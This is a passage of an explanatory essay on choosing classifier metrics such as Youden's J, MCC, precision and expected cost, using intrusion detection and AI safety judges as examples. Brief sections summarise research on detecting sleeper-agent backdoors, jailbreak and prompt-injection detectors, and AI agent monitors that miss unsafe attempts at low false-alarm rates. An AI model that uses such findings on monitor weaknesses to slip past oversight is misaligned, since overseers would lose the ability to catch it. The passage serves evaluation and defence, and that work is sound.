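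Chicco and colleagues illustrate this reading with their own example, in which three unprepared students take a test of yes-or-no questions. The students copy 25%, 50% and 75% of the correct answers, respectively, and guess the rest. Each student's J equals the share copied, regardless of how many correct answers are "yes" or how often the student guesses "yes". MCC can differ from that share when the proportion of "yes" among the student's answers differs from the proportion in the answer key.

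Suppose "yes" is correct for only 1% of the questions, and two students each copy three quarters of the answers. On the remaining questions, one guesses "yes" half the time and the other guesses "yes" 1% of the time. Both have a J of 0.75, which correctly measures how much they copied. But the first student has an MCC of 0.22 and is right in 7% of their "yes" answers, while the second has an MCC of 0.75 and is right in 75% of theirs. J doesn't reflect this difference, which matters a lot to somebody who has to act on every "yes".

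Peirce's model also fits real filters only loosely. Any classifier whose TPR exceeds its FPR has the same two rates as some mixture of knowledge and guessing, however it actually works. Filter B (TPR 0.60, FPR 0.0001) has a J of 0.60, so under the model it makes an informed decision in 60% of cases. Yet it classifies 99.99% of harmless cases correctly. Under the model, this is because the ignorant witness, who decides the remaining cases, almost always answers "harmless". Interpreting J as the probability of an informed decision requires accepting this description of the filter.

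The argument works better against F1. Powers describes language software that had to decide whether "water" was a noun or a verb. The word is a noun about 90% of the time, and developers found that they could raise the F-score by having the program always answer "noun". Recall is then 100% and precision 90%, which gives an F1 of 0.95. J is zero, because the program answers "noun" just as often when the word is a verb. On CICDDoS2019, the intrusion dataset made up almost entirely of attacks, a rule that flags every record would likewise have an F1 above 0.99 and a J of zero. Its MCC would also be zero by convention, so the example gives no reason to choose J over MCC.

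Powers recommends J when one set of labels is a gold standard and the costs of the errors are unknown, and MCC when neither set has more authority than the other. The first case usually applies to safety classifiers, since developers score them against labels they treat as correct, although Powers remarks that gold standards are "usually rather tarnished".

### Comparing classifiers from different test sets

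A practical argument for J concerns published results. Chicco and colleagues imagine two publications, each testing a classifier for the same task on its own set of 200 cases.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful cases in its test set | 100 of 200 | 10 of 200 |
| TPR | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| FPR | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| J | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| MCC | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A reader who compares the MCCs would choose classifier A, although B catches a larger share of harmful cases and wrongly flags a smaller share of harmless ones. A's MCC is higher only because its test set is balanced. If both classifiers ran on the same test set, B would have the higher MCC, by 0.6 to 0.4 on the balanced set and 0.3 to 0.2 on the imbalanced one. This is why Chicco and colleagues recommend J for comparisons across datasets, provided the two test sets contain similar kinds of cases.

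This is a sound objection to comparing MCCs at different prevalences, but a weaker argument for J in particular, because B is better on both error rates and would score better on any sensible measure at the same prevalence. J has an advantage when a publication gives only one number, because J needs no adjustment for prevalence, while readers cannot adjust an MCC for prevalence from its value alone. When one classifier catches more harm and the other raises fewer false alarms, as with Filters A and B, comparing them at the same prevalence does not settle which is better. Using J to choose between them treats one percentage point of TPR as worth one percentage point of FPR, however rare harm is.

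In 2021, Chicco and colleagues listed studies that had used informedness, and none were on intrusion detection. Most were by Powers, and the others dealt with image recognition, text mining and vehicle tracking. Balanced accuracy, which is equivalent to J, does have supporters in intrusion detection, such as Subasi and colleagues.

In a neighbouring part of security, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) use J to detect image classifiers whose makers have secretly trained them to respond to an unrelated kind of picture (*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*). In their scenario, a consumer protection authority trains 14 clean models and 14 tampered ones, measures how far each lies from the clean group, and sets the alarm threshold where J is highest. Berta and colleagues chose J because it suits unbalanced data, takes account of true negatives and treats the two classes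 alike. In some set-ups the method separated the two groups perfectly, giving a J of 1.

However, their groups were equal in size, so J is accuracy on another scale. The choice of J would matter more if the authority had many clean models and few tampered ones. They add that an authority could set the threshold with another measure if it cared more about one kind of error.

### Judges that measure how often a model misbehaves

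Collot and colleagues, who work at Meta, make a more specific argument about classifiers used for measurement. Developers often compare language models by how frequently their responses break a safety policy. They give each model the same prompts and have a judge, usually another language model, label the responses. They use the labels to estimate each model's violation rate, not to block responses, and the estimate can influence release decisions. The developers choose the judge beforehand by testing it on a "golden set" of responses with trusted labels.

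If a share φ of a model's responses are violations, the judge will on average flag

β = TPR × φ + FPR × (1 − φ) = FPR + J × φ.

When the developers compare two models, the FPR term cancels. A true difference of Δφ between the models' violation rates becomes a measured difference of J × Δφ, so J is the share of the true difference that the judge measures. Suppose one model breaks the policy in 3% of its responses and another in 1%. On average, a judge with a J of 0.61 would show a gap of 1.2 percentage points, and one with a J of 0.49 would show a gap of 1.0.

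Collot and colleagues ask that a measure be independent of prevalence, keep its meaning when the two labels are swapped, and reflect performance on both classes. J satisfies all three conditions. They prefer it to AUROC because it needs only the final yes-or-no labels, so it also works for human annotators, who give no scores. They do not discuss MCC by name, but for yes-or-no labels it is the Pearson correlation, which they reject along with Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two raters. They argue that a judge's accuracy against the truth matters more than its consistency with another rater.

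Their main example compares two judges on a golden set of 1,000 responses, of which 83 are violations.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| FPR | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| J | 0.61 | 0.49 |

Judge B has higher accuracy and F1, but Judge A has a higher J. Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge and that developers would have chosen B if they had relied on accuracy and F1.

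They support this with a simulation of 100,000 scenarios. Each scenario has three judges and five models with true violation rates between 1% and 50%. Each judge ranks the models based on a sample of their responses, and the best judge is the one that orders the most pairs of models correctly. They then use each measure to select a judge based on its performance on a separate simulated golden set.

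| Measure used to choose the judge | Picked the best judge | Average loss in ranking accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (equivalent to J) | 75.2% | 0.033 |
| Macro-F1 (average of the F1 scores for the two classes) | 70.7% | 0.049 |
| Accuracy | 67.5% | 0.067 |
| F1 | 61.7% | 0.094 |

Balanced accuracy also had the smallest loss when Collot and colleagues varied the number of labelled examples and the prevalence of violations in the golden set. With accuracy, the loss more than doubled as violations went from common to very rare.

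The simulation is good evidence against choosing a judge by accuracy or F1 in the conditions it covers. It doesn't show whether J is better than MCC, because MCC was not included. The conditions also differ from ordinary safety work. Collot and colleagues drew each judge's TPR and FPR independently, anywhere from 0 to 1, so half the simulated judges were worse than guessing, and on average the judges flagged half of all harmless responses. In the test with very rare violations, violations were rare only in the golden set, and the models' own rates still ranged up to 50%. The paper also gives inconsistent sample sizes for the same results, with 200 responses per model and 800 golden examples in the main text but 2,000 of each in the appendix.

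### The effect of a limited sample

The equation for β describes averages, but a developer has a limited number of responses, so a measured gap between two models may be due to chance. A judge that preserves more of the real difference can still be the worse choice if it also adds more noise. Collot and colleagues do not calculate this effect. The calculation below uses only their equation and the counts they publish.

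Suppose a judge labels n responses from each of two models whose violation rates are both close to φ.

1. The measured difference is J × Δφ on average.
2. Each model's flagged share varies by chance with a variance of about β(1 − β) / n, so the standard error of the difference is √[ 2β(1 − β) / n ].
3. Dividing the difference by its standard error shows how clearly it stands out: J × Δφ × √[ n / 2β(1 − β) ].
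4. Since MCC = J × √[ φ(1 − φ) / β(1 − β) ], the same quantity equals MCC × Δφ × √[ n / 2φ(1 − φ) ].

Only MCC differs between judges in the last expression, so at a given prevalence, the judge with the highest MCC makes a real difference easiest to detect. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and any other judge needs 1 / MCC² times as many responses to detect the same difference equally clearly. At an MCC of 0.5, it needs four times as many.

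For the two judges in the main example, whose J stays at 0.61 and 0.49, the results are as follows.

| Violation rate of the models | 20% | 8.3% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, Judge A | 0.555 | 0.427 | 0.171 | 0.055 |
| MCC, Judge B | 0.519 | 0.423 | 0.180 | 0.059 |
| Responses needed, Judge A (perfect judge = 1) | 3.3 | 5.5 | 34 | 330 |
| Responses needed, Judge B (perfect judge = 1) | 3.7 | 5.6 | 31 | 291 |

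At 8.3%, the prevalence in the golden set, the judges are almost equally good at detecting differences. Judge A is better above a prevalence of about 7%, and Judge B is better below it. To detect a gap between violation rates of 0.75% and 1.25% at two standard errors, a developer would need about 109,000 responses per model with Judge A and 98,000 with Judge B. A perfect judge would need about 3,200. The difference between A and B at 1% is small, and with only 83 violations in the golden set, it could easily be due to chance. These figures do not establish that B is better at that prevalence, but they weaken the claim that A clearly is.

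A second example from Collot and colleagues is stronger evidence against J. Two judges label another golden set of 1,000 responses, 200 of them positive. The first catches 50 of the positives and raises 20 false alarms, while the second catches 40 and raises none. The first has the higher J (0.225 to 0.200), and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. But its MCC is lower (0.35 to 0.41), so at that prevalence it would need about a third more responses to detect the same difference between models. Given these counts, the second judge detects small differences better at any prevalence below about 60%.

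The gap can be much wider for classifiers with very different false alarm rates. If Filters A and B were used to compare models with violation rates near 0.1%, the measured difference between two models would be 89% of the real difference with Filter A and 60% with Filter B. Yet Filter A would need about seven times as many responses as Filter B to detect the difference, because most of the responses it flags at that prevalence are harmless and the number of these false alarms varies by chance.

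Preserving a large share of the difference is not valuable in itself, because a developer who knows J can divide the measured difference by it to recover the true difference on average. The division magnifies the noise by the same factor, so it doesn't make the difference stand out any more or less clearly. For the same reason, the threshold with the highest J, which Collot and colleagues recommend, is not generally the best one for comparing models that rarely misbehave. The calculation favors the threshold with the highest MCC at the models' expected violation rate, which will often be stricter.

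J is still useful to a developer who does not know that rate, or whose models differ so much that no single value of φ describes them. An MCC taken straight from the golden set could then be misleading, because the set's prevalence may have little to do with the models' behaviour. The choice between J and MCC matters less with a very large number of responses, because chance variation becomes negligible and any judge with a J above zero will rank the models correctly, provided its error rates are the same for all of them.

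### Limits that Collot and colleagues acknowledge

Collot and colleagues list that last condition among the limits of their argument, which assumes that a judge's TPR and FPR stay the same from one model to the next. Language models acting as judges may favour their own responses or those of related models, and even small shifts in these rates matter when violations are rare. If Judge A's FPR were one percentage point higher on one model's responses than on another's, the measured violation rates would differ by about one point even if the true rates were equal. A true difference of one point would add only 0.61 points to the measured difference.

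They also accept that balanced accuracy does not fully describe a judge's errors. A judge with a higher score may have lower precision or a higher FPR, and a safety team may care most about catching violations. They advise developers to also look at the four counts and the error rates for each class.

With more than two classes, balanced accuracy weights each class equally, so a rare class with few or unreliable labels can make the whole score unstable. Developers may then prefer to weight the classes differently. Collot and colleagues write that choosing a judge for high-stakes uses still requires qualitative inspection, checks for bias and secondary measures such as the raw TPR and FPR.

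## The case for reporting false alarm rates and precision at a stated prevalence

Collot and colleagues treat the error rates behind J as secondary measures, but many security researchers would put them first. These researchers think no single summary should lead a report, because J and MCC both combine the false alarm rate with the detection rate, and when harmful events are rare, the false alarm rate largely determines whether a detector is usable. They would report TPR and FPR separately, along with the resulting precision at a stated prevalence.

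### A million audit records a day

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes the argument with an imaginary computer installation. It has a few servers, a few tens of workstations and a couple of dozen users, and produces about a million audit records (log entries) a day. Intruders make two attempts a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 records in a million belong to an intrusion, a prevalence of 2 in 100,000. Axelsson treats every ten records as one event, which gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions.

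Suppose the detector catches every intrusion. With an FPR of 1 in 100,000, it raises about one false alarm a day, so two in three alarms are real. With an FPR of 1 in 1,000, it raises about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2% of alarms are real. Axelsson considers a TPR of 0.7 more realistic than perfect detection. The table adds J and MCC, which Axelsson did not calculate.

| TPR | FPR | False alarms per day | Precision | J | MCC |
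|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.99999 | 0.82 |
| 0.7 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.69999 | 0.64 |
| 1.0 | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.02 | 0.999 | 0.14 |

False alarms rise a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but J falls by less than 0.001. J also ranks the last detector far above the middle one, although 98% of the last detector's alarms are false. MCC reverses that order and drops sharply as false alarms increase. But nobody could tell from an MCC of 0.14 that the security officer will face 100 false alarms a day.

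The detection rate has much less effect on precision. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.7 at the stricter FPR reduces precision only from 0.67 to 0.58. Axelsson concludes that a detector's performance depends more on how well it suppresses false alarms than on how well it recognises intrusions. Axelsson therefore wants researchers to judge false alarms against the number of intrusions they expect to detect rather than against the number of harmless events.

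Axelsson then compared published results with a target of 70% detection at an FPR of 1 in 100,000. Several systems had FPRs ten to a thousand times higher, so in the imaginary installation about one in ten to one in a thousand of their alarms would be real. A few systems came close to the target, but Axelsson doubted that their results would carry over to the field.

### How many false alarms an operator will tolerate

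Whether a precision of 2% makes a detector useless depends on who reads its alarms. Axelsson assumes a single security officer who has other duties and can respond to only a few alarms, especially if about half are false. Security researchers often call the share of alarms that are false (one minus precision) the "false alarm rate", but they also use that name for FPR, which can be very different. In the first row of the table, a third of the alarms are false but the FPR is only 0.001%. The number of alarms also matters, and Axelsson thinks 100 a day would be intolerable if half were false.

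Axelsson admits that no one had tested this experimentally in intrusion detection. He relied on research on operators in places such as power stations, paper mills and large ships. It seemed to show that 50% was a generous limit, since most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false.

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) later asked 52 volunteers at a university to judge 50 alarms from a simulated IDS. The alarms were about users who had apparently logged in from two distant cities within an impossibly short time, and the volunteers had to escalate real alarms and dismiss false ones. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took about 40% longer, and the median precision of its escalations was 0.33, compared with 0.80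 in the first group. The two groups did not differ significantly in the share of real alarms they escalated.

Most of the fall in precision seems to be the base-rate effect again. Both groups judged about three quarters of their alarms correctly. Going by the published averages, volunteers in the first group escalated about 28% of the false alarms, and those in the second about 23%. If the first group had seen the second group's mix of alarms and kept its own error rates, its precision would have been about 0.31. The experiment supports the claim that false alarms take up time, but it does not show that people stop trusting the detector. It was unlikely to show this, because the session lasted less than an hour and nobody learned whether their decisions were right.

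Other evidence suggests that 50% is not a hard limit. Layman and Roden cite reports that more than 90% of alarms from typical intrusion detectors are false, yet organisations continue to use them. In *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019) suggest, partly from personal experience, that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms because these reinforce their sense of what normal activity looks like. Since the limit is so uncertain, it makes sense to report precision itself, so that each team can apply its own limit.

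### Plotting detection against precision

A table like the one above covers only a few operating points at one prevalence. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, wanted to show the whole range. They begin with a company choosing between two detectors, one of which catches a tenth more attacks but raises a hundred times as many false alarms. They argue that an ROC curve, which would show both rates, can mislead when attacks are rare.

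Their main example is a detector from a 1998 evaluation by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which 6.52 of every 100,000 events were attacks. At that prevalence, TPR must be about 15,000 times FPR for half the alarms to be right. Even a detector that catches every attack needs an FPR below about 0.0006 for one alarm in ten to be right. On an ordinary ROC plot, all operating points with a precision of at least 10% therefore lie in the leftmost 0.06% of the horizontal axis. Cárdenas and colleagues ask whether a reader can tell if an FPR of 0.001 is much better than one of 0.005. The two points would be almost indistinguishable on the plot, but with a TPR of 0.67, precision would be about 4% at the first and less than 1% at the second.

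They plot TPR on the vertical axis and precision on the horizontal, with a separate curve for each prevalence of interest, and call the result the intrusion detector operating characteristic (IDOC). They also considered plotting precision against negative predictive value (NPV), but NPV is so close to one when attacks are rare that small differences in it are hard to interpret. A detector that raises alarms at random produces a vertical line where precision equals prevalence. Users who are unsure how common attacks are can draw curves for the range they consider plausible and see how much the results depend on prevalence.

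One operating point from the DARPA example has a TPR of 0.67 and an FPR of 0.000276. Its J is 0.67 at every prevalence, but its precision changes as prevalence changes.

| Attacks per million events | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 65.2 | 10 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.024 | 0.002 |

Brabec and colleagues suggest plotting such a row as a curve, with prevalence on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Their curve shows one operating point at every prevalence, whereas the IDOC shows every operating point at a few prevalences. They also warn that a precision-recall curve has little value without a stated prevalence. Ranking two classifiers by the area under that curve can give one order at a prevalence of 10% and the reverse at 0.1%.

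Researchers have been slow to adopt this advice. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half relied at least partly on inappropriate performance measures. They recommend discussing false positives in relation to the base rate so readers can judge the workload, and drawing ROC curves only up to a false positive rate that a user could tolerate.

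### Detection at a fixed false alarm rate

Precision depends on prevalence, which is sometimes unknown. In a membership inference attack, an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's data was used to train a model, and the share of the population whose data was used is often unknown. For this reason, in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) prefer TPR and FPR to precision. They recommend plotting the ROC curve with logarithmic scales on both axes, so that FPRs from 0.001 to 0.01 get as much space as those from 0.1 to 1. For a quick comparison, they suggest reporting TPR at one very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

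Carlini and colleagues' argument against balanced accuracy applies equally to J. They imagine one attack that identifies a known 0.1% of people perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for any given person. Both have a balanced accuracy of 50.05%, or a J of 0.001, but the first seriously breaches some people's privacy while the second is practically useless. They found a similar problem in a real attack, which had a balanced accuracy of 60% but did no better than chance at identifying members at any FPR below 20%.

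The objection is weaker against MCC. If the first attacker flags only the members it is sure of, its J is still 0.001, but its MCC on a balanced test set is 0.022, compared with 0.001 for the second attacker. Both MCC values look negligible, but reporting TPR at an FPR of zero would make the difference clear.

The practice has since spread to AI alignment, where one proposal is that anyone presenting a classifier for misaligned behaviour should report TPR at FPRs of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05, along with a log-scale ROC curve. Anthropic's early work on detecting "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears, prompted the proposal. The detectors had AUROCs of around 99%, so a better detector could score only slightly higher. A reply gave TPRs of 0.26, 0.89 and 0.97 at those FPRs for the main result. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how the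 choice of measure affects the threshold chosen. The table applies them to 100,000 cases, of which 100 are harmful.

| FPR | Harmful cases caught | False alarms | Precision | J | MCC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 26 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 0.01 | 89 | 999 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 97 | 4,995 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Of these three thresholds, J is highest at the loosest, MCC at the middle one and F1 at the strictest. As Cárdenas and colleagues explain, maximising J means loosening the threshold for as long as TPR rises faster than FPR. Between FPRs of 0.01 and 0.05, TPR rises by about seven percentage points and FPR by only four, so J increases. But the rise in FPR applies to 99,900 harmless cases and the rise in TPR to only 100 harmful ones, so each extra harmful case caught comes with about 540 more false alarms. A team might accept that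 for a catastrophic harm, but J's formula doesn't account for how many false alarms the team would accept.

Several recent papers on AI monitoring report detection at low FPRs, and the results are often much less impressive than the AUROCs. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. The probe they chose had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. But on the test data, their best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at an FPR of 1%, while the best language model monitor caught 55%. They concluded that neither the probes nor most of the alternatives could work alone where false positives directly affect users. Prompted Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, had a lower AUROC than the probes but caught more high-stakes cases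 at the 1% FPR.

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Among the detectors that use a model's internal signals, average AUROC reached 0.962, but at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, none caught more than 42% of attacks on average across twelve attack types. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a monitor for AI agents had an AUROC of 0.922 but, at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, caught none of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt. Gao considers 38 cases too few for a firm conclusion.

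Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, also evaluate detectors at fixed low FPRs, on the grounds that harmless prompts often dominate real traffic. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a study of lie detection in language models, instead uses AUROC as its main measure and leaves strict FPR limits to future work. That is reasonable because the study's purpose is to find out how models represent lies internally, not to build a working detector.

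### Which false alarm rate to choose

One objection is that the chosen false positive rate is only a convention. Tehabsim and colleagues regard 1% as closer to what deployment requires, but they also report results at 5% so that readers can compare them with earlier work. Neither number is based on a calculation of how many false alarms users or reviewers can tolerate.

A small change in the chosen false positive rate (FPR) can also greatly change the share of attacks a detector catches. On one model, Tehabsim and colleagues found that a detector caught 11% of one type of jailbreak at a measured FPR of 5.4%, but 100% at 7.6%. Two reports with slightly different thresholds could reach opposite conclusions about the same detector, which is a good reason to follow Carlini and colleagues and publish the full curve as well.

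The convention is easier to judge when readers know the prevalence. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the highest FPR that achieves a required precision P:

FPR = TPR × [φ / (1 − φ)] × [(1 − P) / P].

At prevalence φ, even a detector that catches every harmful case needs an FPR no higher than φ / (1 − φ), or roughly φ when harm is rare, for at least half its flags to be right. An FPR of 0.001, the strictest of the three in the alignment proposal, is therefore low enough at a prevalence of 0.1% only if the detector catches nearly everything. In Axelsson's installation, where prevalence is 2 in 100,000, that rate is at least 50 times too high, and false alarms would far outnumber real detections.

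Other uses allow a much higher rate. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that their probes could serve as a first filter that needs little computation, with a more computationally intensive monitor checking what they flag. False positives would then mostly waste computing time, and the team considers even FPRs of 20% to 40% potentially useful. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) sets the threshold so that a monitor flags as many harmless prompts as the model already refuses. This bases the rate on the model's behaviour rather than on a round number, although the model's existing refusal rate may itself be too high or too low.

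An FPR also needs a unit. Axelsson counted ten records as one event and acknowledged that different detectors and attacks might need different units. Gao shows how much the unit matters for AI agents, which a monitor may check many times during one task. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a harmless task with ten checks has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Even at 1% per check, the chance is almost 10%. A team that reviews whole tasks could therefore face many more interruptions than it would expect from the reported FPR.

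### Curves that cross and numbers that do not rank

Another objection is that two ROC curves can cross, so the detector that is better at one FPR may be worse at another. Tehabsim and colleagues found this with two detectors for Llama-3. One, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation with those of known harmless and malicious prompts, and the other is a linear probe.

| Average share of attacks caught | Threshold set for 1% FPR | Threshold set for 5% FPR |
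|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.174 | 0.742 |
| Linear probe | 0.416 | 0.683 |

MTK has the higher AUROC and, at the looser threshold, the higher J (0.71 to 0.65), but the probe catches more than twice as many attacks at the stricter threshold. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports a milder reversal between two retrained versions of a guard model. At an FPR of 0.1%, the first caught 60% of a set of harmful requests and the second 47%. At 10%, they caught 97% and 98%. The set contained only 105 requests, so the second version's lead at 10% is about one request.

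Crossing ROC curves are a problem for a report that gives TPR at only one FPR, but a worse one for J, MCC and AUROC, which don't show the crossing at all. If a report gives TPR at two or three well-spaced FPRs, readers can at least see that the classifiers' order changes.

Some classifiers, such as Filters A and B, cannot be compared this way because they give only a yes or a no, so each has a single operating point. Axelsson notes that a user can create intermediate points by making some decisions at random. To lower Filter A's FPR from 0.01 to B's 0.0001, its user would have to ignore 99 of every 100 flags at random, which would reduce its TPR from 0.90 to 0.009, far below B's 0.60. Raising B's FPR to 0.01 with random flags would hardly increase its TPR, leaving it far below A's 0.90. A real classifier with adjustable scores would probably lose less than this, but readers cannot know how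 much unless its developers publish the curve.

The remaining objection is that reporting several numbers does not rank the classifiers. At a prevalence of 0.1%, Filter A has a TPR of 0.90 and a precision of 0.08, while Filter B has a TPR of 0.60 and a precision of 0.86. A buyer can see from these four figures how each filter would perform, but not which one to buy. A developer who needs to test thousands of thresholds automatically, or choose one of many candidates, needs a rule for combining the figures. If one classifier has a higher TPR at every FPR, it is the better choice at any prevalence. Otherwise, somebody has to decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one more harmful case.

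## The case for expected cost

Decision theory makes that choice by putting a price on each kind of mistake. On this view, one detector is better than another if the people who rely on it lose less. The average loss per case, or expected cost, is

expected cost = φ × (1 − TPR) × cost of a miss + (1 − φ) × FPR × cost of a false alarm.

The first term is the share of all cases that are harmful and that the detector misses, multiplied by the cost of a miss. The second is the share that are harmless and that the detector flags, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. The ratio of these two costs is enough to determine which detector has the lower expected cost, so we need to specify only how many false alarms are as bad as one miss.

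### Pricing an intrusion

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, applied this reasoning to network security. In their account, the cost of a false alarm is the responder's time plus the slower service users get during the investigation. The cost of a miss is the damage an intruder does while undetected and the work of restoring the system. For critical systems, it could also include errors the intruder causes the system to make, such as shutting down a power grid.

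In a worked example based on the 1998 DARPA evaluation, 43 of 660,000 network sessions in a day were intrusion attempts, and a miss is assumed to be as bad as 500 false alarms. For one detector, the setting with the lowest expected cost has a TPR of 0.72 and an FPR of 0.00015. In a day it would miss about 12 intrusions and raise 99 false alarms, a loss equal to about 6,100 false alarms. With no detector, the loss would equal 21,500 false alarms.

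Whether the detector is worth using depends on how common intrusions are. If fewer than about 7 in 100 million sessions were intrusions, the operator would do best to ignore every alarm. If more than about 7 in 1,000 were, it would be cheaper to treat every session as an attack, because the detector's misses would cost more than responding to everything. Between these limits, the best threshold becomes looser as intrusions become more common.

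Ulvila and Gaffney reject the area under the ROC curve as a measure of a detector's value because the curve doesn't include the cost of errors or the prevalence of attacks. Two of their detectors have curves that never cross, so the one with the higher curve is better. But the size of its advantage depends on both cost and prevalence, and the advantage disappears once attacks are so prevalent that the operator should treat everything as an attack.

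### The price built into Youden's index

Anyone who picks the detector with the highest J has also picked a price, perhaps without knowing it. Suppose a miss costs (1 − φ) / φ false alarms. Then, counted in false alarms,

expected cost = (1 − φ) × (1 − TPR) + (1 − φ) × FPR = (1 − φ) × (1 − J).

At that ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost, the detector with the highest J always has the lowest expected cost, but at any other ratio J ranks some pairs of detectors in the wrong order. The ratio at which J and expected cost agree rises steeply as harm becomes rarer.

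| Prevalence | 50% | 25% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms that one miss must be worth | 1 | 3 | 9 | 99 | 999 | 9,999 |

Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, proves this for medical tests. Contrary to Youden's own description, the index treats the two errors as equally undesirable only when half the cases are positive. Smits doubts that people's views of how serious each error is really change with prevalence in this way. Lung cancer is more common in men, but it is hard to imagine an oncologist considering a missed case less serious in a man than in a woman for that reason.

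It can still be right to treat a miss as far worse than a false alarm. Smits objects to using J by default but accepts it for screening a population in which disease is rare, if a positive result only sends somebody to a doctor. A safety classifier that passes its flags to a more thorough monitor is in a similar position, but the developers of one that blocks users' requests outright would have to explain why a miss is as bad as 9,999 wrongly blocked requests.

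At least one AI safety study uses J by default. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) tests guardrail classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from Toxigen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements. Its "optimal" threshold is the one that maximizes J. On that balanced sample, J gives a miss and a false alarm equal weight. If one message in 10,000 were harmful in use, the same threshold would be optimal only if a miss were as bad as 9,999 false alarms. The study also gives a "pessimistic" threshold, the lowest score of any known harmful record, so that the classifier misses none of them. A team that insists on this threshold acts as if no number of false alarms could outweigh a miss.

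### The break-even price for Filters A and B

In a million cases at a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, Filter A catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and Filter B catches 60. Filter A also raises 9,899 more false alarms (9,999 against 100), or about 330 for each extra case it catches. It is therefore cheaper only if a miss costs more than about 330 false alarms. For any prevalence, the break-even price is

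(FPR of A − FPR of B) / (TPR of A − TPR of B) × (1 − φ) / φ = 0.033 × (1 − φ) / φ,

which gives about 33 at a prevalence of 0.1% and 3.3 at 1%.

J always favours Filter A because the weight it implies for a miss relative to a false alarm is about 30 times the break-even weight. MCC switches from A to B when prevalence falls to just over 2%, where the break-even weight is about 1.5. A team would want to switch at that point only if it regarded a miss as barely worse than a false alarm. A team that regards a miss as 100 times as bad should keep Filter A until prevalence falls to about 0.03%.

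### Whether MCC and F1 are still needed

Ferrer argues in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) that expected cost makes both MCC and F1 unnecessary, and repeats the argument in *No Need for Ad-Hoc Substitutes* (2025), published in a machine learning journal. One practical argument for expected cost is that developers can calculate it for the deployment prevalence from test-set error rates, as they can with precision and MCC.

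Ferrer also divides the classifier's expected cost by the expected cost of the better of two trivial rules, flagging everything or flagging nothing. A result above 1 means users would be better off without the classifier. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, if a miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms, Filter A scores 0.20 and Filter B 0.40. If a miss counts as much as only 100 false alarms, B scores 0.41 but A scores 1.10. Filter A would then be worse than no filter, although its J is still 0.89.

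Accuracy assigns both types of error the same cost, while balanced accuracy makes the cost of each error inversely proportional to how common the true class is. MCC and F1 do not correspond to any fixed costs, and Ferrer thinks they reward the wrong things. One example compares three classifiers that each make 250 errors on a set of 500 positives and 500 negatives.

| Positives missed | Negatives wrongly flagged | J | MCC |
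|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 125 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 250 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

MCC is higher for the two classifiers that make one decision much more often than the other, though one flags too much and the other too little. Ferrer does not consider it good or bad for a classifier to make a particular decision more often, and so sees no reason to reward favoring one.

The example against F1 has 100 positives and 900 negatives. A classifier misses 10 of the positives and wrongly flags 90 of the negatives, so it makes 100 errors, as many as a rule that never flags anything. If the two kinds of error cost the same, the classifier is no better than that rule, but its F1 is 0.64 and the rule's is zero. If a miss costs twice as much as a false alarm, the classifier's normalised cost falls from 1 to 0.55. Ferrer argues that somebody who wants to reward the classifier for catching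 more positives can explicitly assign a higher cost to a miss, instead of relying on F1 to do it indirectly.

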